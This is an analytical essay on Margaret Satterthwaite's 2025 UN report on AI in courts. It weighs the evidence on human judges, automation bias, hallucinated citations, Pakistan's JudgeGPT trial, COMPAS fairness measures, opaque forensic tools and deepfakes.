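# The risks of AI in courts according to Margaret Satterthwaite's 2025 UN report

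## The report and the rights it applies to AI

Courts in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from transcribing hearings to predicting whether a defendant will offend again. In July 2025 Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations (UN) Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, issued *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (UN document A/80/169), a 21-page report on what these tools mean for the right to a fair trial. Satterthwaite (2025) accepted that AI can help courts and the people who depend on them, but warned that it can bring errors and bias into judgments, keep parties from challenging the evidence against them, and give governments and technology companies power over judges.

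### What a Special Rapporteur can do

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, appoints Special Rapporteurs, who are unpaid independent experts, to report on one subject each. The UN created Satterthwaite's post in 1994 in response to growing attacks on judges, lawyers and court officials, according to NYU Law's *UN Human Rights Council appoints Margaret Satterthwaite ’99 as a special rapporteur*. Satterthwaite, a professor of clinical law at New York University, has held it since November 2022. The Council extended the post's mandate for another three years in July 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026).

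The Special Rapporteur has modest powers, which Satterthwaite (2024) explained in *Remarks of Margaret Satterthwaite*, a speech to the International Association of Judges. She writes to governments about individual complaints and later makes her concerns public. She visits countries, usually two a year, but only when their governments invite her. She also writes two thematic reports a year, one for the UN Human Rights Council and one for the UN General Assembly, which received the AI report. She called all this "soft power". When the Council renewed the mandate in 2014, it only urged governments to cooperate with the Special Rapporteur. She cannot overturn a judgment or order a court to stop using an AI tool, and her reports do not bind states, so the AI report's weight depends on the law and evidence behind it.

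### How Satterthwaite made the report

In her first report to the UN Human Rights Council (2023), Satterthwaite listed AI among the main challenges to judicial independence and promised to examine it in depth (paras. 27–28). The UN Secretary-General examined the subject before she did, in *Human rights in the administration of justice* (2024, document A/79/296). His report describes judges who had consulted chatbots about bail law and sentencing, and courts that were piloting "AI judge" programs under close human supervision (para. 9). It also covers most of the threats that Satterthwaite later discussed: defendants who do not know that AI played a part in their case (para. 17), governments or companies that shape a court's software (para. 19), and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion uncritically (para. 20).

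Satterthwaite summarises the Secretary-General's concerns in paragraph 12 of her report. The two documents are less separate than they look. On threats to independence, the Secretary-General cited her 2023 report, and she then cited him. On automation bias, both draw on a 2023 training toolkit from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, so their warnings come largely from one source.

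Satterthwaite asked states, human rights institutions, civil society and scholars for written submissions, according to the European Criminal Bar Association's reply, ECBA (2025). The deadline was 2 May 2025 (The Advocates for Human Rights, 2025). She also consulted judges online. The International Association of Judges' *On line meetings with the UN Special Rapporteur* (2025) records meetings for Latin America on 24 April, Europe and North America on 29 April, Asia and Oceania on 1 May, and Africa on 2 May, and lists 28 jurisdictions. Participants welcomed AI for translation and transcription but broadly agreed that it could not replace the sensitive work of judging. Satterthwaite held separate consultations with UNESCO experts and people who build legal help tools. The report came out on 16 July. She presented it to the General Assembly on 22 October, when the UN issued the press release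 *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025).

This method produced a report with four kinds of statement. Satterthwaite's own conclusions tend to open with words such as "The Special Rapporteur considers" (para. 11). She also relays statements by other UN bodies, as in paragraphs 12 and 13, and cites published studies, which vary a good deal in strength. She usually attributes what judges told her only by region, as in "Consultation with judges from Africa", without naming or counting the judges. Such passages are good evidence that some judges have a concern, but they cannot show how many share it or whether what they fear has happened.

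### The legal standards

In many states no legislation deals specifically with AI (para. 15), so Satterthwaite works from older human rights law. Her main text is article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds the states that have ratified it. The article makes everyone equal before the courts and gives them a right to a fair and public hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. It also covers trial without unreasonable delay, a lawyer of one's own choosing and, in criminal cases, a free interpreter (para. 9). AI might help with some of these rights.

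The Human Rights Committee interpreted article 14 in General Comment 32 in 2007. The Committee is a group of experts who monitor the Covenant, and is separate from the Human Rights Council. It treats the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal as absolute (para. 10), so a government cannot justify a court that lacks independence on the grounds that it saves money or clears a backlog. General comments do not bind states as the Covenant does, but they are the standard guide to its meaning. Satterthwaite also relies on the Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary, a non-binding UN text from 1985. They rule out improper influence on judges "from any quarter or for any reason", which is broad enough to include influence from a software supplier.

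Judicial independence is judges' freedom to decide cases without pressure or interference from anyone, including government and private companies. If a judge grants bail to a protester although the justice ministry's software recommended detention, and the ministry then opens disciplinary proceedings against her for it, the ministry has interfered with her independence, even if she is unbiased. The Secretary-General addressed this kind of case in 2024, writing that judges should not be sanctioned for departing from a machine's suggestion (para. 20).

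Impartiality means deciding without personal bias and appearing unbiased to a reasonable observer. A judge who owns shares in the defendant company does not appear unbiased, however fairly he rules. Equality of arms means that all parties to a case have the same procedural rights, including the chance to contest the other side's evidence. If a prosecutor relies on a facial recognition match and the court does not let the defence ask how often the software gets faces wrong, the court breaks this rule, and the trial is unfair even if the judge is independent and unbiased.

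To these standards Satterthwaite adds a reading of her own, that the right to a tribunal requires a human judge (para. 11).

### Which uses of AI the report covers

The report covers both predictive AI, which uses patterns in past data to forecast events such as reoffending or the outcome of a case, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a request (para. 2). Predictive systems include risk assessment tools, which score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Satterthwaite lists the likely main uses of AI in judges' own work as legal research, searching for precedents, summarising submissions and evidence, predicting outcomes, assessing risk, drafting opinions or routine orders, and proofreading (para. 49). She gives no figures for any of these uses. In court administration, AI can also be used for case allocation, the assignment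 of an incoming case to a particular judge (para. 39). She leaves out the regulation of lawyers' use of AI because bar associations have already studied it extensively (para. 7).

Paragraph 49 also separates tools that a judiciary or a court adopts under an official policy from unregulated use by individual judges. Brazil's VICTOR, which helps the Supreme Court decide whether appeals are admissible, is an official tool. A judge who pastes a witness statement into a free chatbot at home is an example of unregulated use, and her court may never learn of it. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), calls unauthorised use of commercial AI tools "shadow AI". A court can test an official tool in advance and put conditions in the contract, which it can't do with shadow AI. But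 official adoption is also risky, because whoever controls the tool can influence every judge who uses it.

### How common AI is in courts

Satterthwaite relies on one survey for the scale of AI use in courts. UNESCO found in 2023 that up to 44% of "judicial operators", not all of whom are judges, had used AI for work, while 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines (para. 17). The survey drew over 500 responses from 96 countries, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, a conference notice from the UN's telecommunications agency. That is an average of about five people per country, too few to describe any one court system. Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, an account of the session where UNESCO presented the results, emphasises that most respondents did not use AI for work, and that those who did mainly used it to search for documents or help with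 drafting.

UNESCO's draft guidelines for courts (2024) describe the 9% differently, as the share of respondents whose organisations had issued guidelines or provided AI training, so the share with guidelines alone may be even lower. With no better figures available, the UN Development Programme's *Asia Pacific risks widening justice gaps without action* still quoted these for the world as a whole in June 2026, along with the finding that 73% of respondents wanted mandatory regulation.

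*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful survey, of US federal judges. It was emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 serving judges in the study population, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Research was the most common use, and judges preferred AI built into legal databases such as Westlaw to general chatbots. They were only somewhat better prepared than UNESCO's respondents: 45.5% said their court administration had provided no AI training, and 24.1% had no official policy on AI.

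Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, as Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the judges who did not respond use AI, the share of users in the sample drops to about 14%. The rise from 44% to 60% does not measure growth, because the two surveys asked different people about different tools. There is firmer evidence of growth in official tools. CEPEJ's database, which covers mostly European justice systems, listed 176 court technology tools by June 2026, including 51 additions from 2025. Not all of the tools use AI, but most of the newer ones do. Of the 51 additions, 33 support decisions, for instance by summarising texts or calculating compensation.

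### The benefits Satterthwaite accepts and her test for adoption

Satterthwaite describes many benefits of AI. Mexico's Supreme Court uses a system named Sor Juana to put rulings into plain language (para. 21), and in Nigeria a tool called Podus offers free legal first aid over WhatsApp in three local languages (para. 23). Inside the courts, AI can translate, transcribe hearings and sort incoming cases (paras. 33–35), which matters most to people in pretrial detention, about a third of the world's prisoners (para. 36). Judges told her that it saves time on summaries and on searching large bodies of evidence (para. 50), and she thinks it could help check sentencing patterns for racial disparities (para. 51). The evidence for these benefits is limited, and much of it comes from governments and developers describing their own tools. In a field study of legal aid that she cites, 90% of professionals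 with free access to AI products reported higher productivity (para. 38), but this figure reflects their own impressions. The AI tool VICTOR does in seconds a task that takes a person 44 minutes (para. 34), but that comparison doesn't measure its accuracy.

Satterthwaite says the decision to adopt an AI tool should depend on which justice problem it would solve, whether it is fit for that purpose, and whether a less risky solution, perhaps one with little or no technology, would work instead (summary; paras. 3 and 63). She also wants the climate impact to be considered and judges to make the decision (para. 65).

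The test is Satterthwaite's answer to "techno-solutionism", a term she does not define. It means adopting technology as a solution before identifying the problem. A government trying to improve access to justice might introduce an online assistant that helps people file complaints, but this only lengthens the queue if the bodies that hear complaints are already full (para. 31). Some states reported switching off their chatbots because so few people used them (para. 30). A year later, CEPEJ similarly concluded that developers of court AI often pursue technology for its own sake. It also found no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, and no country that systematically collects data on the effects. Most courts would therefore struggle, for now, to say whether their AI is fit for purpose. Satterthwaite suggests that studies like a randomised trial in Pakistan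 could help. The trial compares judges who have a custom tool called JudgeGPT with judges who do not (para. 50).

The test involves weighing, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute right. Satterthwaite gives the example of Brazil, where over 80 million cases await judgment and "many believe" that speeding up adjudication justifies the risks of an AI tool (para. 47). She does not name anyone who believes this, and her footnote supports only the size of the backlog. By her own account of the law, a state may not give up an independent tribunal in exchange for other benefits. Weighing is compatible with that right only if the tool leaves the decision to the judge, and she concedes that the line between assisting judges and interfering in their decisions is "extremely difficult" to draw (para. 54).

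## Human judges and their reliance on AI

Satterthwaite holds that a tribunal needs a human judge (paras. 11 and 52) and recommends that states uphold the right to one (para. 67(a)). She makes no exception for small claims, because a litigant may depend heavily on a small sum (para. 43). Some states already use, or are considering, automated decisions for high-volume cases such as air passenger complaints, with a human judge supervising (para. 37). Whether this supervision is enough depends on how much the judge actually decides, which is harder to establish than whether there is a judge.

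### The legal basis

Article 14 of the Covenant and article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantee a fair trial in similar words, but neither explicitly requires a judge to be human. Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, points out that states drafted the Convention in 1950, when nobody needed to spell this out, and that European courts have not yet dealt with a case about an AI judge. Anyone who claims a right to a human judge must therefore derive it from the words "independent and impartial tribunal" or from the purpose of a fair trial.

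Marcin Górski, whose 2023 essay Farooqui summarises, argues that an algorithm can never be independent in the way a judge is, because it remains a tool of the people who design and control it. This is a strong argument against a system that a ministry or a company can alter at will, but a weaker one against a system that judges themselves commission and control.

Zou and Lefley (2025), in *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, base their argument on human dignity, which they say includes protection from dehumanisation. A person judged by a machine may go unheard and receives no human judgement or empathy. Zou and Lefley conclude that article 6, read in light of human dignity, "strongly suggests" a need to keep human judges at the core of the judicial process. Farooqui attributes to them the stronger claim that article 6 includes a right to a human judge.

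The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe had already called for a guaranteed right to a human judge in 2021, and later helped to organise Satterthwaite's consultations (para. 5). The Council of Europe's December 2025 guidelines on generative AI in courts make effective access to a human judge a core principle. None of this binds states, and Satterthwaite's interpretation of article 14, though reasonable and increasingly popular, is not settled law.

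### The reasons for a human judge

The judges Satterthwaite consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions, and she reports several reasons (para. 52). Some cases, such as those in family courts, need sensitivity and human understanding. A criminal defendant's dignity requires that a human determine guilt. AI cannot reason, so it cannot give a reasoned decision. For the family court example, she cites her consultation with people who build legal help tools. She gives no source for the other two reasons.

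The argument from understanding depends on human judges giving each case individual attention, which they do not always do. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment tools, cites an experiment on bail in which a rule using only two factors best predicted the decisions of about three-quarters of participants. It also lists studies in which irrelevant numbers or a defendant's ethnicity swayed judges. No experiment can settle the argument from dignity, because it concerns who may condemn a person, however well or badly they do it.

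The claim that AI cannot reason is easier to test and is the least convincing of the three. Posner and Saran examined how GPT-4o, now an old model, applied precedent and whether legally irrelevant factors affected its decisions. According to Suttle's *Judge Dread?* (2026), they concluded that it applied precedent correctly and was less influenced by sympathy for the defendant than real judges are.

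A better objection is that a model's written reasons may not explain its decision. Suttle notes that even a model's designers have only a vague idea of how it reaches a particular conclusion. Human judges' written reasons may not explain their decisions either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on US federal courts, which say they weigh up to thirteen factors when deciding whether consumers would confuse two trademarks but appear to rely on two. However, a human judge, unlike a model, has sworn an oath and can face discipline for a dishonest judgment.

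AI judges may also be too easy to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this on cases that had divided appeal judges in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. Four AI models of varying quality wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. The researchers randomised which "advocate" argued which side and repeated the procedure 24,000 times. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if advocacy made no difference. The strongest beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of cases, depending on the judging model (Suttle).

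Human judges had disagreed on these cases, so good arguments ought to have some influence. The researchers had no human comparison, so they could not say whether AI judges are more persuadable than human ones. The wide variation between models is still a problem for any court that might rely on one, because the court's choice of model could change who wins.

Satterthwaite's remaining reason is public legitimacy. She quotes a 2025 ruling of Pakistan's Supreme Court, *Ishfaq Ahmed v Mushtaq Ahmed*, under which legitimacy depends on the belief "that a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience" (para. 61). Courting The Law's *Judicial Use of AI in Pakistan* reports that the ruling, by Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, allows AI to help with legal research, clearer language and managing caseloads, but not to take over the judge's task of interpreting the law.

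People regard machine judging as less fair than human judging, but even minimal human review can eliminate this gap. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people in two experiments to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the gap among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

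The participants assessed other people's cases, and someone who had lost her own might be harder to satisfy. But people can hold the belief that Pakistan's Supreme Court described even when no human has truly listened, so public trust is a poor guide to whether judges are still deciding cases themselves.

### A judgment with invented authorities

In *FJL v TGO*, decided on 31 July 2026, a Johannesburg court heard an appeal against the immediate enforcement of an order keeping two children in their private school. AI may have helped to write the earlier judgment, which was given by an acting judge. Shortly before the hearing, the appellant's lawyers listed 11 discrepancies in that judgment. Some real cases had the wrong citations, some quotations combined passages from other cases, and one authority, cited five times, did not exist. A librarian and a court researcher confirmed the errors,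 according to *The right to a human judge*, a commentary by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel.

In a separate concurring opinion, Judge Opperman called AI hallucination the most plausible explanation for the non-existent case, but did not find that the acting judge had used AI. If the evidence had shown that "the true decision maker was a machine", Opperman wrote, the judgment would have infringed the constitutional right to a hearing before a court. That statement is not binding, because the outcome did not depend on it. Webber Wentzel believe it is the first by a South African judge to call machine adjudication unconstitutional. The acting judge has not yet been heard, and Opperman referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council.

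A litigant could hardly have proved more, because South African judges' deliberations are confidential and courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence otherwise. The best evidence would be in the drafting process, which the parties cannot see. Requiring judges to disclose AI use, as South Africa's judiciary is reportedly considering, would help.

Invented citations are weak evidence of whether a judge or a chatbot decided a case. A judge might reach her own conclusion and then ask a chatbot for authorities to support it, which could leave false citations in a decision she made herself. Another might adopt the chatbot's conclusion and correct every citation, leaving no trace that the chatbot had made the decision.

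### Where assistance becomes decision

An AI tool can change a judge's decision even if it doesn't propose one. Satterthwaite gives the example of a summary of evidence that leaves out or plays down certain features, leading the judge to disregard them (para. 54). Suppose a witness changed his account halfway through a long trial, and the summary gives only the final version. Even if every sentence in the summary is true, the judge may convict someone she would have acquitted after reading the transcript. A tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity can also alter its legal meaning.

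The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews an AI output before it takes effect. Satterthwaite thinks this often fails to ensure that the judge has decided independently (para. 54). A new service from the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside the courts, illustrates her concern. The association's chief technology officer said the idea was "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output (Suttle), which leaves the human in a secondary role.

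Satterthwaite also writes of a "myth of verification" (para. 55). A judge cannot inspect an algorithm to see whether flawed or discriminatory data shaped its output, and a judge who repeats the work by hand loses the time the tool was supposed to save.

The word "myth" fits summaries and risk scores much better than it fits citations. Looking up a citation takes much less time than finding the right case, and the lawyers in *FJL v TGO* checked theirs with a librarian's help. Checking a summary for omissions requires reading the original text. A risk score is harder still to check, since the judge may not know how the tool produced it and cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

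Citations need checking. Satterthwaite cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time (para. 53). They asked the tools about 200 legal questions in 2024 and counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates cover much more than invented cases. The rates are high for the kind of product that US federal judges prefer to general chatbots, but they describe the 2024 versions, and applying them to current versions would require a new test.

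By July 2026, one database listed 1,598 cases in which lawyers or litigants had filed AI-drafted submissions with hallucinated sources (Suttle). These are only the mistakes that came to light, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many submissions AI helped to draft.

### Automation bias in bail decisions

Satterthwaite fears that automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's suggestions, can erode judges' discretion almost unnoticed, especially when a tool proposes an outcome (para. 56). She also quotes UNESCO, which says that judges might start explaining why they departed from the machine's answer instead of why they decided as they did (para. 13).

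A judge can rely on an AI tool without automation bias if she has good reason to trust it, for example because a court has tested a translation program on similar documents and found it accurate. A judge who accepts a risk score without asking whether it fits the defendant does show automation bias, even if the score turns out to be right. Loss of skill is a separate harm (para. 57). A judge who carefully checks every AI draft may still find, after some years, that she can no longer write a judgment without an AI draft.

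A high rate of agreement between judges and an AI tool is weak evidence that the judges rely on it. To measure reliance, researchers need to know what judges would have decided without the tool and whether they follow it when it is wrong. In paragraph 56, Satterthwaite cites a 2019 law review article but no experiments, although results from a randomised trial had been available since 2020.

That trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores arrested people's risk based on their age and criminal history. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release without a deposit. Judges saw the assessment in randomly selected cases and decided the others without it.

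*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases. Judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but went against it in roughly 30% of cases. Their error rate did not change. An error means either releasing someone who then missed court or was arrested again, or imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither. The tool alone would have made more errors than the judges, particularly by imposing unnecessary cash bail, and so would a large language model.

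The tool therefore had some influence on judges without making them more accurate. This is compatible with slight automation bias, but not with judges simply following its recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. A small average effect can also hide larger effects that cancel out. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found little overall effect, but some signs that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

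Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of studies. They found that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions and that judges often override them, and they saw no evidence of over-reliance. One of the studies found that a tool's influence declined over time. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm by departing from it, but others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, even though such addresses predicted little.

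This evidence weakens Satterthwaite's warning as it applies to risk scores, at least in the United States, where most of the studies took place. It can't be extended to generative AI, which the review excludes. A risk score is one of many things a judge hears about a defendant, whereas an AI-drafted judgment already contains a conclusion and reasons, so an overworked judge can simply sign it.

### The JudgeGPT trial

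Satterthwaite hoped a trial in Pakistan would measure AI's effect on judges, and it has now produced results for generative AI. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. The second, of 180, received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 judges took only the general course. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes for passages relevant to a judge's question. Its answers link to those passages so that the judge can check them.

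Courts where more judges had both the tool and the training resolved more cases. At the median share, about a fifth of judges, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1%, but that result is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and training, against 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choices 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

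The gain in resolved cases is encouraging, but it comes from comparing districts over a single year after the first judges were trained. The researchers also built the tool they tested, with advice from Justice Shah, who wrote the Supreme Court's ruling on AI.

Neither appeals nor writing scores can show whether judges deferred to JudgeGPT. People appeal when they think they can win and can afford to try, and they may not know that AI contributed to the judgment. If a judge adopts a sound AI draft without thinking, there may be nothing to appeal. Her opinion may also score higher for clarity and legal reasoning, because these models are good at writing fluent text. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence of legal errors, but they will take years to appear and would not show deference to correct advice. To measure deference, researchers would have to vary the AI's advice at random,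 including wrong advice, and see how often judges in a simulated case followed it.

In the chat logs, nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked JudgeGPT to do central parts of their own job, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order without much input from them. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not use it as an autonomous decision-maker. That is a fair description of most prompts, but a fifth is a lot given that the training for the tool stressed that judges remain responsible. The logs do not show how much of these answers the judges adopted.

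There is less evidence on whether judges lose skills by using AI. Satterthwaite relies on a written submission and on judges' worries (para. 57). Judges from common law countries, where courts develop the law through their decisions, wondered whether AI would make the law stagnate, because a model draws on past material. Judges from civil law countries, which rely more on codes, feared that AI would push them to follow precedents inappropriately. These predictions are plausible, but to test them, researchers would have to take the tool away after long use and compare the judges' work with that of colleagues who never had it. The Pakistani researchers did not do this.

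### Training and guidelines

Satterthwaite recommends that legal education and judges' continuing training cover AI's uses and risks, and that judiciaries adopt guidelines, with resources from the state (para. 65). The trial in Pakistan supports her recommendation on training. Judges who learned to use JudgeGPT used it more to improve text and summarise, and less for open-ended legal questions, where hallucination is more likely and checking takes longer.

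But the course presented summarising as a valuable, low-risk use of AI, whereas Satterthwaite gives it as an example of how a tool can sway a decision unnoticed. Training that concentrates on invented cases may leave judges less wary of summaries that omit evidence. Guidelines could require judges to read the most important evidence before relying on a summary of it, though this would take up some of the time the tool saves.

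## Biased tools, secret methods and unequal parties

A judge who thinks critically about an AI tool's advice can still go wrong if the tool makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Satterthwaite says there is "well-documented evidence" that judicial AI tools replicate and even worsen human biases (para. 60). Her one example is COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that some US courts use in bail and sentencing decisions.

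### The COMPAS error rates

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports error rates for 7,214 people. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or above (medium or high) as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

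| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a medium or high score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a low score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

Satterthwaite loosely describes COMPAS as a sentencing aid that wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The underlying figures, 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, cover only people with no new arrest and do not concern sentencing. Broward County mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, and ProPublica discarded scores from other stages. The figures also do not show how many people judges jailed because of a wrong score.

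ProPublica also made a mistake when building its dataset, which inflated the share of defendants who reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts that share at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction hardly changes the first two rows of the table, so the racial gap in errors remains. The percentages in the last row are probably too high.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its tool was fair because a given score meant a similar likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures of 63% and 59% roughly support this. Both sides can be right because ProPublica looked at everyone who did not reoffend and counted how many had a raised score, whereas Northpointe looked at everyone with a given score and counted how many reoffended.

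Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags as risky reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, or about 17%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

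This follows from a general formula. Let *r* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is then *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *r*/(1 − *r*). If *s* and *v* are equal across groups, this share is higher in the group with the higher *r*, unless the tool makes no mistakes. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Pollanen (2026) recounts in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when such rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot equalise *v*, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged and the share of reoffenders missed all at once.

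Arrests, however, are a poor measure of crime. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, Black defendants will have more new arrests even if they commit no more offences, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will rate them as higher risk. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that age, which risk tools use, correlates with race in US criminal data because Black defendants tend to be younger.

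Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalysed the COMPAS data with methods designed to separate causes from correlations. They found that common statistical models of the COMPAS type made the racial bias in the data worse. They also dispute the usual objection that a fairer tool must be less accurate. That objection treats arrests as an accurate record of crime, so a correction for biased policing looks like an error. This is a good argument against taking measured accuracy at face value, but it cannot establish how accurate a corrected tool would be, because nobody has reliable data on who actually commits crimes.

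Pollanen adds that heavy policing can make risk scores less reliable for the people who live with it. Many tools count past arrests, missed court dates and pending charges. If harmless people in one neighbourhood collect more of these, the tool flags more of them, and a flag becomes weaker evidence of risk. This result comes from a simplified mathematical model, which shows the direction of the effect but not its size in any real court. Studies of real tools are more reassuring. In a review of 11 studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. The review used the kind of measure Northpointe favours and might have reached a different conclusion with ProPublica's.

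Satterthwaite tells judges to ensure that "discrimination is not built into" any AI tool they use (para. 60), but she doesn't choose a measure of discrimination. If she means that a tool must treat groups equally by every measure, no useful tool can comply. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) also don't choose one. They suggest training AI systems to flag all groups at the same rate, or to make errors at the same rate in each group (guidelines, para. 72), but these aims can conflict.

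A court therefore has to choose. In detention decisions, the share of harmless people whom the tool wrongly flags should carry the most weight, because they could lose their liberty for no reason. But to equalise that share, a court might have to set different cut-offs for Black and white defendants, and so treat people with the same score differently because of their race. Courts should at least publish all the error rates for each group, so that defendants can see which choice the court made.

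### Evidence the defence cannot test

Satterthwaite says the "black box nature of AI" makes evidence hard to challenge (para. 40), but her examples have little to do with AI's complexity. Three problems can cause this difficulty, and each needs a different remedy. Some methods are too complex for anyone to explain. Others are simple enough to explain, but the companies that own them claim them as trade secrets. In some cases the defence never learns that the police used AI.

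When a method is too complex to explain, seeing the code helps the defence very little. A neural network that matches faces may contain millions of numbers, none of which means anything on its own. The defence needs to know how often the system is wrong in conditions like those of the case, such as blurred night-time footage. Independent testers can measure that without explaining how the system works.

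Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a simple weighted sum. A defence lawyer could probably follow the calculation if the company published it.

Satterthwaite's main example of trade secrecy is ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones around a city to detect and locate gunfire. She reports that US courts have admitted its evidence in 200 criminal cases, sometimes without an admissibility hearing, while its developers withheld the source code (para. 40). She takes the number from a 2023 law review article by Brendan Max. The number shows that courts readily accept such evidence, but not how often it was wrong or whether it led to any convictions.

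If a prosecutor uses a ShotSpotter alert to place a shooting on a defendant's street, the defence needs to know how often the system mistakes fireworks for gunshots and how precisely it locates sounds. The source code alone would not answer either question, though it might reveal faults that tests miss. A judge can order the company to show the code to a defence expert in confidence, so that the defence can examine it without exposing the trade secret to competitors.

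Facial recognition can contribute to a prosecution without appearing in the court record. Satterthwaite describes police using the software to find a suspect, then showing a witness his photograph among several others (para. 40). If the witness picks him, the prosecution can rely on that identification at trial and never mention the software. She gives no figures on how often this happens.

The witness's identification isn't independent of the software's match, though it looks as if it is. The software searches for the face most like the one in the footage, so an innocent man it selects probably resembles the offender, and the witness may pick him because of that resemblance. A defence lawyer who knew about the search could explain this to the jury and ask who else the software had suggested.

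### Faked evidence and hidden instructions

Satterthwaite also warns that deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI, may affect the fairness of trials and make people more sceptical of audio and video evidence (para. 41). A court might convict someone based on a fake recording, or a guilty defendant might persuade the court that a genuine one is fake. The second danger grows as the public learns how good deepfakes have become, even if few are ever used in court. Satterthwaite cites a 2023 law journal article but no cases.

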